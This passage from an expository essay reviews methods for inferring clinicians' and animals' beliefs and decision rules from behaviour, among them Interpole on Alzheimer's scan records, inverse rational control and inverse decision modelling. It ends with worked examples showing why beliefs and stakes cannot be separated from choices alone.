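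The fitted model produces a path of estimated beliefs about each patient. For one patient with normal functioning, the path stays near the boundary between the two actions, and the patient has a scan at about half of the visits. Another patient seems to be declining from mild impairment towards dementia and has a scan at every visit. Hüyük and colleagues used these paths to look for two kinds of questionable care.

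Hüyük and colleagues called a diagnosis belated if the patient had no scan at a visit where the model put the probability of a scan above 50%, and a later scan then raised the estimated belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%. This applied to 6.5% of patients. One of them had no scan at the first two visits, and the scan at the third brought the estimated belief in cognitive impairment close to certainty. They conclude that the doctor could have known a year earlier.

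They called a scan uninformative if it barely changed the estimated belief and no other result would have changed it much either. The second condition matters because a scan can be worth ordering even if it confirms what the doctor expected. Another patient's last scan barely changed the estimated belief, but the dementia ratings already suggested impairment, and a different result could have moved the belief sharply towards impairment. By this definition, 19% of all scans were uninformative, as were 26% of scans for patients who had signs of impairment or dementia from their first visit.

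Both figures depend on the estimated beliefs, which nobody can check against what the doctors thought. "Belated" means later than doctors in these records usually made the diagnosis, and their usual practice may not be good practice. The cut-off for an uninformative scan is half a standard deviation below the average change in belief, so some scans will usually fall below it no matter how useful scans are in general. The breakdown by sex is also inconsistent with another of the paper's tables. The reported rates of belated diagnosis, 7.2% for women and 6.0% for men, imply that half of the affected patients were men, but the other table puts the share at 61%.

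None of these findings is an estimate of bias, because Hüyük and colleagues do not compare the error rates that the doctors seem to assume with the true accuracy of the scans. The records also pool the decisions of many doctors, so the estimated beliefs may not describe any individual doctor.

### Did doctors choose the scans?

ADNI's own rules raise a more basic doubt. Its *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) planned MRI scans at fixed intervals for all 800 participants in the first phase. Healthy participants, those with mild impairment and those with mild Alzheimer's disease were all due for scans at the start, six months and twelve months, which would cover all three visits in a typical record. If a participant in that phase had no scan, the most likely explanations are a missed appointment, an unusable image or a gap in the database.

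The 1,737 patients must include people from later phases, which had different timetables. The protocol for the second phase, ADNI (2010), as amended in 2015, sets a scan every two years for participants who joined without Alzheimer's disease, whether or not their diagnosis has since worsened ("regardless of conversion status").

Hüyük and colleagues treat every scan as a doctor's choice. To the extent that the study's schedule determined who had a scan, the boundary that Interpole fits describes that schedule and the study's missing data, and a "belated diagnosis" may just reflect a participant missing a scheduled scan. Doctors may have had some discretion, for instance over participants who found scans difficult, but a model of diagnostic reasoning would still describe most of the decisions poorly. The 6.5% and 19% figures are therefore weak evidence about doctors.

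### What clinicians made of it

Hüyük and colleagues also surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China, without telling them which method was under study. They showed each clinician one patient's history in three forms: the latest scan decision and results, the complete record, and the path of beliefs that Interpole had estimated. All nine preferred the path of beliefs. Seven also preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of how doctors order scans.

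The survey asked which display expressed a given hypothesis most readily, so it is evidence that clinicians like the format, but not that the beliefs are right. One clinician who liked the triangles called the hypothesis behind them false, writing that international guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of cognitive impairment, such as those that need surgery. The clinician added that a Cochrane review had found MRI too inaccurate to help diagnose dementia early. In the example patient, the worsening dementia rating had revealed the condition, and the doctor had probably ordered the scan to rule out an alternative.

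If that is right, the model has no state for the condition the doctor was worried about. A doctor who suspects a tumour has a reason to order a scan that has little to do with how likely she thinks dementia is. Interpole's only states are normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia, so it can only fit her order using a belief about those three. The fit to her actions might be reasonable, but the estimated belief would partly reflect her suspicion of a tumour.

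Another clinician objected to the three states because cognitive function is a continuum and the diagnoses are only points on it. The clinician also thought the triangle's edge between normal functioning and dementia could suggest that patients can develop dementia without first having mild impairment.

Hüyük and colleagues say that, for real doctors, Interpole only offers an interpretable explanation of how the agent is "effectively" behaving and does not identify the agent's real intentions. For the simulated doctor, they make the stronger claim that Interpole recovers the underlying explanation of her behaviour, which they can support because they know her true beliefs.

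### Later models of the same records

Researchers have since tried other interpretable models on the ADNI records. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) represent the doctor's behaviour as a decision tree that changes from visit to visit. The tree uses the patient's latest observations and a learned summary of the history to compute the probability of each action. Pace and colleagues chose not to map beliefs to actions because they wanted to show how each new observation affects the decision.

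Pace and colleagues' tree recommends few scans for healthy patients, more for patients with mild impairment, and none for patients whose dementia is already certain. They point out that this resembles published diagnostic guidelines. They also argue that Interpole cannot represent this pattern, but a straight line can separate the mild-impairment corner of the triangle from the other two.

Pace and colleagues also tested both models on 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor gives treatment if any of the last three tests was positive. POETREE scored 0.99 and Interpole 0.84. The doctor's rule depends on how recently a test was positive, which a belief about whether the patient is ill does not track. The rule is a fair example of behaviour that a belief model can misdescribe, although Pace and colleagues chose it and it suits a model with a flexible memory.

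Pace and colleagues found that 6.7% of patients in the ADNI records had a scan later than expected, which they describe as comparable to Interpole's 6.5%. However, they used a different definition, counting a scan as late only if their model, POETREE, predicted with 90% certainty that the doctor would order an earlier one. The similar figures also don't support Interpole's estimated beliefs, because POETREE doesn't estimate beliefs.

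Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, combine a neural network with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The network uses the patient's history to set the weights, and the regression applies them to the latest observations. A reader can see how much each observation counted at a particular visit, but not how the network derived the weights from the history. Their criticism that Interpole doesn't explain how its beliefs relate to earlier observations is too harsh, because Bayes' rule and the estimated T and O specify that relation exactly, although nobody could read it off the triangle.

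Neither POETREE nor Contextualized Policy Recovery separates beliefs from decisions. If a doctor is slow to order scans, either model could describe when she orders them and what she responds to, but could not show whether she underestimates the risk of dementia or judges it correctly and tolerates it.

*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these models, but not Interpole, on 1,605 ADNI patients. The table gives the AUROC for predicting scans in each of the four papers.

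| Model | Hüyük and colleagues | Pace and colleagues | Deuschel and colleagues | Matsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpole | 0.60 | 0.44 | – | – |
| POETREE's recurrent trees | – | 0.62 | – | 0.63 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | – | – | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.68 |

Interpole's score fell from 0.60 to 0.44, worse than guessing, when Pace and colleagues ran it again. They do not explain the difference. One of them, van der Schaar, had also worked on Interpole, so unfamiliarity with the method is a less likely reason than it would be for outsiders. A different split of the data or a different starting point may have led the search to a poor solution.

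Deuschel and colleagues took Interpole's scores from the two earlier papers rather than running it themselves. Their recurrent networks scored about 0.1 higher than those in the earlier papers, so part of the apparent gap between Interpole and Contextualized Policy Recovery probably comes from how each team prepared the data and trained its models. Still, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.66 in their tests, above every reported score for Interpole, so the model with beliefs has no advantage in predicting these decisions.

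Matsson and colleagues found that a patient's history helps predict who has a scan. Logistic regression scored 0.56 using only the latest observations, and 0.65 with the previous scan decision and running totals of past observations and scans added. A belief is one way to summarise a patient's past, but these totals did nearly as well as the recurrent network. Running totals also rise with the number of visits, so they may partly track the study's timetable. Matsson and colleagues conclude that the recorded variables do not fully explain who had a scan, and suggest differences between institutions and practitioners as a possible reason. Judging by the protocols, another possible reason is that doctors did not decide on many of the scans.

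More recently, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) also models clinicians' choices directly. It uses supervised learning to fit a model of those choices, then derives treatment policies from the model that clinicians can inspect. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the BIAS simulation, or a version in which the algorithm must also estimate the doctor's initial belief.

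## What changes if the agent is assumed to pursue a goal?

Interpole describes when a doctor stops testing, but not what she is trying to achieve. Other methods assume that the agent uses its own beliefs and subjective model to plan towards a reward.

An agent that pursues a goal can still make mistakes. It may plan well but from false beliefs about the world, or impatience, effort or inattention may limit its planning. The methods differ mainly in which of these faults they allow for.

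### Planning well for the wrong world

Inverse rational control, which neuroscientists developed to study animals, attributes nearly all suboptimal behaviour to the animal's subjective model. In the interview *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, defines rational as "optimal but for the wrong model". The observer looks for the assumptions and rewards under which the animal's behaviour would have been optimal.

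The first version, in *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), uses a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle or press a button to open the box in front of it. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward and resting in the middle adds 0.2, while a press subtracts 0.3 and each step of walking subtracts 0.2.

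Wu and colleagues simulated an animal that knows how the task works but has the wrong numbers.

| Quantity (rates are per time step) | In the world | As the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which food appears, box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Rate at which food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Rate at which food disappears, box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rate at which food disappears, box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
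| Colour parameters (further apart means a clearer hint) | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

Like the doctor with her test, the animal trusts the colours too much. It also thinks that food appears and disappears faster than it does. Suppose it has just emptied box 1 and ignores the colours. Four steps later, it thinks there is a 51% chance of food, when the correct figure is 44%. It overestimates the chance for the first eight steps, then underestimates it because it expects food to disappear too quickly.

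An observer who didn't know about these errors would misjudge what the animal wants. A simpler animal that had the same assumptions but looked only one step ahead would press as soon as it thought the chance of food exceeded 30%. Two steps after emptying box 1, it would put the chance at 34% and press. The true chance is 27%, so an observer who assumed the animal knew the true rates would conclude that its penalty for pressing is less than 0.27. Herman and colleagues had already warned that a wrong model of the dynamics can distort the estimated reward in this way.

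### Fitting the assumptions and the rewards

Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the assumptions and the rewards together. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the rates, the colour parameters and the costs.
2. Solve the planning problem for an animal with those assumptions and costs. This gives Q(b, a), the total future reward that the animal expects if it takes action a at belief b.
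3. Go through the record and compute how probable each possible belief was at each moment, given the animal's actions and what it saw.
4. Adjust the guess by gradient ascent so that the recorded actions and the likely changes of belief become more probable, then return to step 2.

The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(b, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature that the algorithm can also estimate. In the simulation τ is 0.2, so an action worth 0.2 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Only this randomness can make the animal depart from its own plan.

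Step 2 is the computationally demanding calculation that Interpole avoids by leaving out the reward. Wu and colleagues simplify it by dividing the belief about each box into a limited number of levels, reasoning that an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%. With finitely many beliefs, the derivatives of Q can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The model also lets the belief drift a little between neighbouring levels, so the observer infers a probability distribution over what the animal believed.

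Wu and colleagues keep the true rates separate from the animal's assumptions, so their likelihood doesn't pull the estimated beliefs towards the truth the way Interpole's does.

The algorithm recovered parameters close to the simulated animal's own from 5,000 time steps of behaviour, and the beliefs it estimated correlated strongly with those the animal actually held. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited similar times between presses.

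Wu and colleagues describe the remaining errors as a mismatch in which food appears more often and disappears less often, offset by a higher cost of pressing the button. They seem to be comparing the estimates with the simulated animal, because that animal assumes that food disappears *faster* than it really does. If so, the algorithm overestimated the animal's optimism about food, and also overestimated the cost of pressing to account for why the animal didn't press more often. The behaviour of the second animal is weak evidence against such errors, since errors that offset each other leave behaviour much the same. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the discrepancy.

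### When the observer cannot see what the agent sees

The foraging task assumes that the observer sees the same colours as the animal. This assumption is reasonable for a printed test result, but an animal that judges its own speed by eye has noisy impressions that nobody else can record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to this case and to continuous movement.

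The task takes place in virtual reality. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal estimates its position from how the ground's texture flows past. It earns a reward if it stops close enough.

Kwon and colleagues first train a pair of neural networks to plan. The networks take the subjective model, the rewards and the current belief as inputs, and each training episode uses a new set of values for the model and rewards. After training, the observer can look up an approximately optimal action for any combination of assumptions and rewards without solving a new planning problem. Pitkow describes the result to Cashin-Garbutt as a family of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different world. The observer gives them all the animal's task and finds the one that behaves most like the animal.

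To score a candidate, the algorithm has to fill in what the animal might have perceived. It draws 50 possible sequences of impressions and beliefs that fit the recorded movements, then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

Σ [log O(zₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

averaged over the 50 sequences. The first term is the probability of the impression zₜ when the true state is sₜ, and the second is the probability of the action given the belief.

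No observations are recorded here, so the observation term doesn't compare the animal's assumptions with them. It still restricts the model, because the same θ determines both how noisy the animal's impressions are and how noisy the animal believes them to be. The simulated animal can be wrong about how the joystick moves it, but it can't be overconfident in its own eyesight. Such overconfidence would be the closest parallel to the doctor's mistake.

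Kwon and colleagues accurately recovered the parameters of a simulated agent from 500 attempts to reach a firefly, each with 5 to 15 time points. This amount of data is realistic because experimental subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. With fewer attempts, the likelihood was more uneven and its peak lay further from the true values. The simulated agent belonged to the family that the networks had learned to represent, so the test has the same limitation as Interpole's simulations. With a real animal, researchers could also mistake imperfections in the trained networks for features of the animal's mind.

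### From simulated foragers to monkeys and people

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extended the foraging method by looking for the estimated beliefs in neural activity. The behaviour and the neural activity both came from simulated agents, so the paper shows that the analysis can work but provides no evidence about animals.

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied the method to real monkeys. The fitted model reproduced their behaviour in the firefly task. It suggested that when the controls behave unexpectedly, a monkey changes how much weight it gives to what it sees. It also suggested that a monkey values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. But a monkey might neglect targets to the side because it values them less, because turning takes effort or because it doubts that it can turn accurately. The model represents the neglect as a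 difference in value, and nobody can check this against how the monkey actually values the targets.

In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) compared 14 autistic people with 25 non-autistic people on the same kind of task. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. According to the fitted models, they underestimated how fast they were turning and were less reluctant to move the joystick. Someone who underestimates a turn will tend to turn too far, which would explain the curves. Less reluctance to steer would also allow more steering, so preferences could explain part of the difference.

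The groups' differences in any single parameter were small compared with the uncertainty about it, but a weighted combination of the parameters separated the groups better. This would be expected if the data determine certain combinations of beliefs and costs more precisely than the individual beliefs or costs. Chen and colleagues chose the combination of about eight parameters that best separated the groups among these 39 people. They report no test on people whose data were not used to choose it, so some of the separation may be due to chance.

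### Other explanations for the same mistake

Reddy, Dragan and Levine also assume that people plan near-optimally but with a wrong model of the world. Their method infers this model from a person's actions on tasks with known goals. In their study, 12 people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The software estimated each player's idea of the physics and replaced the player's commands with ones that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players did better with this help, which is stronger evidence for the method than a good fit to past behaviour, because badly wrong estimates of what players expected would have produced unhelpful corrections.

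Supplying the goal makes this estimate easier, because when the goal is also unknown, different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. A driver who follows a lorry closely may like short gaps, or she may think that the lorry won't brake. Wei and colleagues, who estimate both rewards and beliefs from offline data, explain that the fitting algorithm can make an expert's recorded action more probable either by raising the reward in the places the action leads to or by changing the subjective model so that the action seems to lead to better places. They warn that the observer cannot disentangle "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics".

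Their remedy is the prior with weight λ, which ties the subjective model to the observed transitions. Wei and colleagues also find that when λ is large, the estimated model matches the data where there are data, but elsewhere the algorithm can choose pessimistic dynamics that make departures from the expert's behaviour look unattractive. This pessimism helps a robot that learns from the expert by discouraging it from trying things that nobody has recorded. In their experiments with simulated robots, the method outperformed earlier ones that learn from fixed data. The pessimism is less useful for finding out what the expert believes, because an expert who never left the main road may have had no view about the side roads, yet the fitted model could make her look afraid of them.

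In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) fitted a related model, a POMDP, to records of ordinary behaviour. They used 1,254 drone recordings of drivers on a Chinese highway, averaging 14 seconds each. The model represents what drivers assume about traffic and which states they prefer. In the model, drivers choose actions that should bring them close to those states and keep their uncertainty about what they will see low. It predicted acceleration better than a standard rule-based model and about as well as neural networks in three of four evaluations. Assuming a goal therefore need not reduce accuracy much, but the recordings cannot confirm the drivers' inferred beliefs or preferences.

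#### Impatience

All of these agents would carry out their plans if their beliefs stayed the same, but people often don't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who may have false beliefs and may also be inconsistent over time. It represents this inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

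Suppose k is 1 and a person values a doughnut at 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 9. At the start of her walk, the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café is five. Their discounted values are 4 ÷ 4 = 1 for the doughnut and 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 for the café, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so she buys the doughnut.

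Evans and colleagues distinguish a "naive" agent, who doesn't foresee this change of mind, from a "sophisticated" one, who foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumed consistent planning would conclude that the naive agent prefers doughnuts, and might be baffled by the sophisticated agent's detour. An observer using the model can instead infer that both prefer the café. In an experiment, people who saw such choices also attributed them to systematic deviations from optimal behaviour, which supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other. Like Baker and colleagues' cartoon student, these agents are fictional and have no actual preferences to recover.

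#### Effort and attention

Reluctance to make an effort can look like poor perception. For example, a person following a moving dot with a cursor may lag behind it. If the observer assumes that the cursor directly shows where the person thinks the dot is, the only explanation for the lag is poor eyesight. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* instead treats the movement as planned to limit both error and effort, so part of the lag can come from avoiding effort.

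Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) extend this approach to nonlinear tasks in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty and behavioral costs*. People also move in order to see better, which makes inference harder because the same movement can serve the goal and improve the belief. They explicitly model the noise in the agent's senses and muscles, and approximate the likelihood by treating the task as linear over short stretches. They report that the method can separate perceptual uncertainty from costs even when the agent moves to gain information. Perceptual uncertainty does not imply a biased belief, though, because a person with blurred vision can allow for the blur.

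Economists have a similar idea called rational inattention. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent decides how closely to look at the world, and looking more closely carries a penalty. The observer estimates this penalty along with the rewards. In such a model, a doctor who only glances at a scan has a vague belief because a closer look isn't worth her time. The observer treats her poor information as part of her plan, whereas an observer using inverse rational control would look for something she has got wrong.

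### Optimism as a number

Inverse rational control estimates the particular numbers an agent has wrong. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar wanted to describe more general tendencies, such as how optimistic one doctor is compared with another. Their framework, inverse decision modelling, starts with a planner, which is any procedure that turns parameters into behaviour. The observer fixes some of the parameters as a standard and estimates the rest.

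An observer could fix the reward function at what doctors ought to care about, then estimate how consistently a doctor pursues it and whether her beliefs are too optimistic. The observer has to fix some parameters, because nothing can be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about how it arises. The fitted model is the closest match to the doctor's behaviour that the remaining parameters can produce, so every doctor receives a score for optimism, even one whose mistakes have nothing to do with optimism.

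Jarrett and colleagues demonstrate the framework with a model of bounded rationality, in which processing information is costly. It has three main parameters.

The first, α, measures how strongly the agent sticks to a default, such as a clinical guideline. The probability of an action is proportional to its default probability multiplied by exp(Q(b, a)/α). If two actions have the same default probability and one is worth 1 unit more, a doctor with α = 0.5 chooses the better one 88% of the time, while a doctor with α = 10 chooses it 52% of the time.

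The second, β, governs optimism. The agent isn't certain how the world works and considers several possible models. A neutral agent weights each model by the evidence, but a biased one also multiplies the weight by exp(K/β), where K is the future value the agent expects if that model is true. Suppose the evidence leaves a doctor undecided between miss rates of 20% and 40%, and she expects 1 more unit of future value if the lower rate is correct. At β = 1.25, which Jarrett and colleagues use for an optimistic agent, she gives the lower rate a weight of 69%. Their pessimistic agent, with β = −0.75, gives it 21%. At β = 1,000, the weight is almost exactly 50%. She applies Bayes' rule under each model, so the bias comes from how she weights the models.

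The third parameter, η, sets the penalty for surprising changes of belief. An agent that dislikes surprise favours actions and models that lead to more familiar beliefs, while an adaptive agent follows the evidence.

Assuming that the agent pursues a goal lets an observer describe biased beliefs and suboptimal decisions with a few numbers that can be compared between doctors. But optimism is relative to a neutral model of the environment, which the observer must supply or estimate from data. If that model understates the accuracy of a test, a well-informed doctor will look optimistic. The optimism parameter also ties errors of belief to wishes. A doctor who overrates a test because of a misprinted leaflet may get the same score as one who overrates it out of hope, although correcting the leaflet would help only the first.

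### How the methods compare

The table covers the methods discussed so far. "Random error" means that the agent usually takes the action it thinks best, and that the worse an action is, the less likely the agent is to take it.

| Method | Taken as known | Estimated | Biased beliefs? | Suboptimal decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpole | Possible states, actions and observations | Subjective model, initial belief, decision boundaries | Yes, through a wrong subjective model | Yes, but with no reward to judge them by |
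| Inverse rational control, Wu and colleagues | Structure of the task, what the agent saw | Subjective model, costs and rewards | Yes | Random error only |
| Inverse rational control, Kwon and colleagues | Structure of the task, true states | Subjective model, sensory noise, costs and rewards | Yes, except about the agent's own sensory noise | Random error only |
| Reddy and colleagues | Goals of several tasks, which outcomes are possible | Subjective model of the dynamics | Yes | Random error only |
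| Wei and colleagues, offline data | True states, how far to trust the agent's model (λ) | Subjective model of the dynamics, rewards | Yes, less so as λ rises | Random error only |
| Wei and colleagues, car following | Number of hidden states, what the driver saw | Subjective model, preferred states | Yes | Random error only |
| Evans and colleagues | Layout of the world, possible kinds of bias | Preferences, beliefs, impatience | Yes, false starting beliefs | Yes, through inconsistency over time |
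| Straub and colleagues | Structure of the task, form of the costs | Sensory and motor noise, costs | Mainly uncertain beliefs | Mostly treated as the result of noise or costs |
| Bounded rationality, Jarrett and colleagues | Usually the reward and a neutral model of the world | Flexibility, optimism, adaptivity | Yes | Yes, through reliance on a default |

### Predictions, and where the errors go

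The main advantage of assuming a goal is that the fitted model can predict behaviour when circumstances change. Take the simple forager that looks one step ahead and presses two steps after emptying box 1. If the penalty for pressing rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the forager will wait until it thinks the chance of food is above 50%, which takes four steps. An observer who had fitted only a boundary would know that the forager presses at about 30%, but would have no reason to expect the boundary to move and no way to predict how far.

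These predictions depend on having separated beliefs from rewards correctly. Suppose the observer wrongly thinks that the forager knows the true rates and that each press reduces its reward by 0.27. If food then starts to return more slowly and the forager learns the new rate from a sign, the observer will expect it to press when the chance is 27%, but it will wait until the chance is 30%. Both explanations fit the forager's past behaviour, but they predict different actions in the new case. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses this problem for AI systems. Since several world models may fit an agent's past behaviour, it gives the range of actions the agent might take under any of them when the data don't support a single prediction.

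Researchers can also avoid assuming a goal. In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) reconstruct a decision process from behaviour without prior knowledge of the organism's internal mechanisms or its environment. This approach suits a single cell, for which it may be unclear what counts as a belief or a reward. But a description of how an organism responds to its surroundings is less useful for predicting what it would do if its options changed.

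Assuming rationality causes a more serious problem for an observer who wants to diagnose mistakes. When Cashin-Garbutt asked whether we can assume that agents behave rationally, Pitkow said that we cannot, but often do. He added that behaviour may seem irrational only because nobody has found the right reason for it, and that all apparent irrationality might turn out to be rational under the right assumptions. This view is useful for studying animals in artificial tasks, where odd behaviour may be a sensible habit from the wild. But an auditor who adopts it will rarely conclude that an agent has a bad decision rule.

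The doctor's colleague reads the test correctly but sends a patient home after two negative results, when he is 69% sure the patient is healthy and the stakes call for 90%. An observer who takes those stakes as given and assumes he is rational must conclude that he was 90% sure. Starting from 50% and using the correct false-alarm rate, he could reach 90% after two negatives only by believing that the test misses 20% of sick patients. The observer therefore wrongly attributes the first doctor's false belief to him.

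If the observer also estimates the stakes, another rational explanation is that the colleague reads the test correctly but thinks discharging a sick patient is only 2.25 times as bad as treating a healthy one, not nine times. That would make 69% the right place to stop. Random error can't explain his behaviour, because he consistently stops early. So an observer using this model will conclude that he is misinformed or unusually tolerant of missed cases, when in fact he shares the hospital's priorities and fails to act on them. An observer who decided he was misinformed would send him the test's true error rates, which he already knows.

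## Why can different beliefs and decision rules produce the same behaviour?

The colleague's observer went wrong because he made a false assumption. But even an observer with unlimited records and no false assumptions may be unable to separate a doctor's beliefs from her decision rule, because doctors who differ in both can do the same thing after every possible sequence of test results.

### Two doctors who always act alike

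Call the doctor who overrates the test Doctor A, and suppose for now that she applies her limits strictly. She starts out 50% sure that a patient is sick. She declares him healthy once she is 90% sure of health, declares him sick once she is 90% sure of disease, and otherwise tests again. On the scale of log-odds of disease, she starts at 0 and stops at −2.20 or +2.20. With the error rates she assumes (20% misses and 40% false alarms), each result moves her by a fixed amount:

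- A positive result adds log(0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 0.69.
- A negative result adds log(0.2 ÷ 0.6) = −1.10.

For a second doctor, Doctor B, all these numbers are half as large. A positive result adds 0.35 to his log-odds, a negative one adds −0.55, and he stops at −1.10 or +1.10. His running total is always half of hers and his limits are half as far away, so they both stop at the same moment. Log-odds of 1.10 correspond to a probability of 75%, so he stops when he is only 75% sure.

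Doctor B is a possible Bayesian only if some test would justify the way he weighs its results. If he thinks the test has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, his two weights require that

(1 − m) ÷ f = √2 and m ÷ (1 − f) = 1 ÷ √3

The solution is m = 28.6% and f = 50.5%. So Doctor B thinks the test is somewhat worse than Doctor A thinks it is, and requires less certainty.

| Results so far | A's log-odds of disease | B's log-odds of disease | A's belief in health | B's belief in health | What both do |
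|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Test again |
| Negative | −1.10 | −0.55 | 75% | 63% | Test again |
| Negative, negative | −2.20 | −1.10 | 90% | 75% | Declare healthy |
| Negative, positive | −0.41 | −0.20 | 60% | 55% | Test again |
| Negative, positive, negative | −1.50 | −0.75 | 82% | 68% | Test again |
| Three positives | 2.08 | 1.04 | 11% | 26% | Test again |
| Four positives | 2.77 | 1.39 | 6% | 20% | Declare sick |

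There is nothing special about one half. If a positive result adds u to the log-odds and a negative one subtracts v, the error rates that produce these weights are

f = (1 − e⁻ᵛ) ÷ (eᵘ − e⁻ᵛ) and m = e⁻ᵛ(1 − f)

Both rates lie between 0 and 1 whenever u and v are positive. Multiplying the weights, the starting log-odds and the limits by any positive number therefore gives a doctor whose beliefs describe a possible test. Doubling Doctor A's numbers gives a doctor who thinks the test misses 8.6% of the sick and flags 22.9% of the healthy, and who stops only when 98.8% sure. With a multiplier close to zero, the doctor thinks a positive result is about 61% likely whether or not the patient is sick, and stops when barely more than 50% sure.

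The two doctors could also behave identically without strict limits. If Doctor A's chance of stopping rose gradually with her log-odds, Doctor B would still match her as long as his chance rose twice as steeply with his. A doctor who departed from Bayes' rule could match her too. If he agreed with Doctor A about the error rates but gave each result only half its proper weight, he would have the same log-odds as Doctor B throughout.

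With the nine-to-one stakes assumed earlier, Doctor A's decision rule is sound and Doctor B's is lax. Telling both doctors the true error rates would therefore fix Doctor A's decisions but not Doctor B's.

### Starting beliefs and stakes

The observer can also shift the scale. Doctor C reads the test as Doctor A does, but starts out 75% sure that a patient is healthy, so his log-odds of disease begin at −1.10 instead of 0. If both his limits are also lower by 1.10, he declares a patient healthy when he is 96.4% sure of it and sick when he is 75% sure. He too acts exactly as Doctor A does, because his belief that the disease is rarer is offset by his greater fear of missing it.

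Decision theorists have known a version of this problem for decades. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from her choices between bets. The derivation assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) adapts a standard example in which that assumption fails. A paralysed man may recover within a year, and his wife values extra money more if he does.

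Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would cost her $10,000 if he recovers and gain her $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must be 90% sure that he will recover. But if money is worth three times as much to her when he is well, she is only 75% sure. As Tsakas explains, her choice determines only a combination of her beliefs and the relative value of money in the two states.

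Her beliefs are hard to infer from her bets if the value of money to her depends on whether her husband recovers. Wanting him to recover isn't enough to cause this problem, because adding a fixed amount of happiness to one state changes none of her choices between bets.

More bets would not help, because for any other belief μ̃ that gives every state some probability, an observer can rescale the utility in each state s:

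ũ(s) = u(s) × μ(s) ÷ μ̃(s)

The probabilities cancel in the expected utility calculation, so every choice stays the same. The formula turns doctor A into doctor C. C puts the chance of health at 75%, where A puts it at 50%, so the observer multiplies everything at stake for healthy patients by 2/3 and everything at stake for sick patients by 2. Relative to what happens to a healthy patient, what happens to a sick one then counts three times as much for C as for A. If A's limits are the best ones for her stakes, C's limits are also the best ones for his. So even an observer who assumes that doctors plan perfectly can't tell A from C unless something else fixes the stakes or the starting belief.

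In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the difficulty "serious" but said he was "willing to live with it" until somebody found something better. Since then, researchers have usually assumed that utility is the same in every state. Tsakas regards this as an arbitrary choice among models that fit equally well, and I see no way for betting data to justify it. In some cases no model with this assumption fits, for example if the wife enjoys financial risk only when her husband is healthy.

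Baccelli (2019) analyses cases where the wife can influence the outcome, say by paying for treatment, and concludes that, in general, this influence is not enough to identify her beliefs. Researchers who study perception have similar difficulty separating what a person expected to see, how clearly she saw it and which errors she minded most.

### What the doctor's actions do reveal

Rescaling and shifting do not change the weight of a positive result relative to a negative one. For Doctors A, B and C, this ratio is 0.69 ÷ 1.10, or 0.63. The correct ratio is 1, because the real test's two error rates are equal and so its positive and negative results should have equal weight.

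After one positive and one negative result, Doctor A puts the chance of disease at 40%, while a doctor who read the test correctly would be back at 50%. This difference affects how they act on mixed results. Suppose a patient's results alternate, starting with a negative. Each positive cancels only part of the negative before it, so Doctor A becomes more confident with each pair of results that the patient is healthy, and stops after the seventh result. Doctors B and C also stop there. A doctor who weighed both results equally and needed two negatives in a row to stop would go on testing this patient forever.

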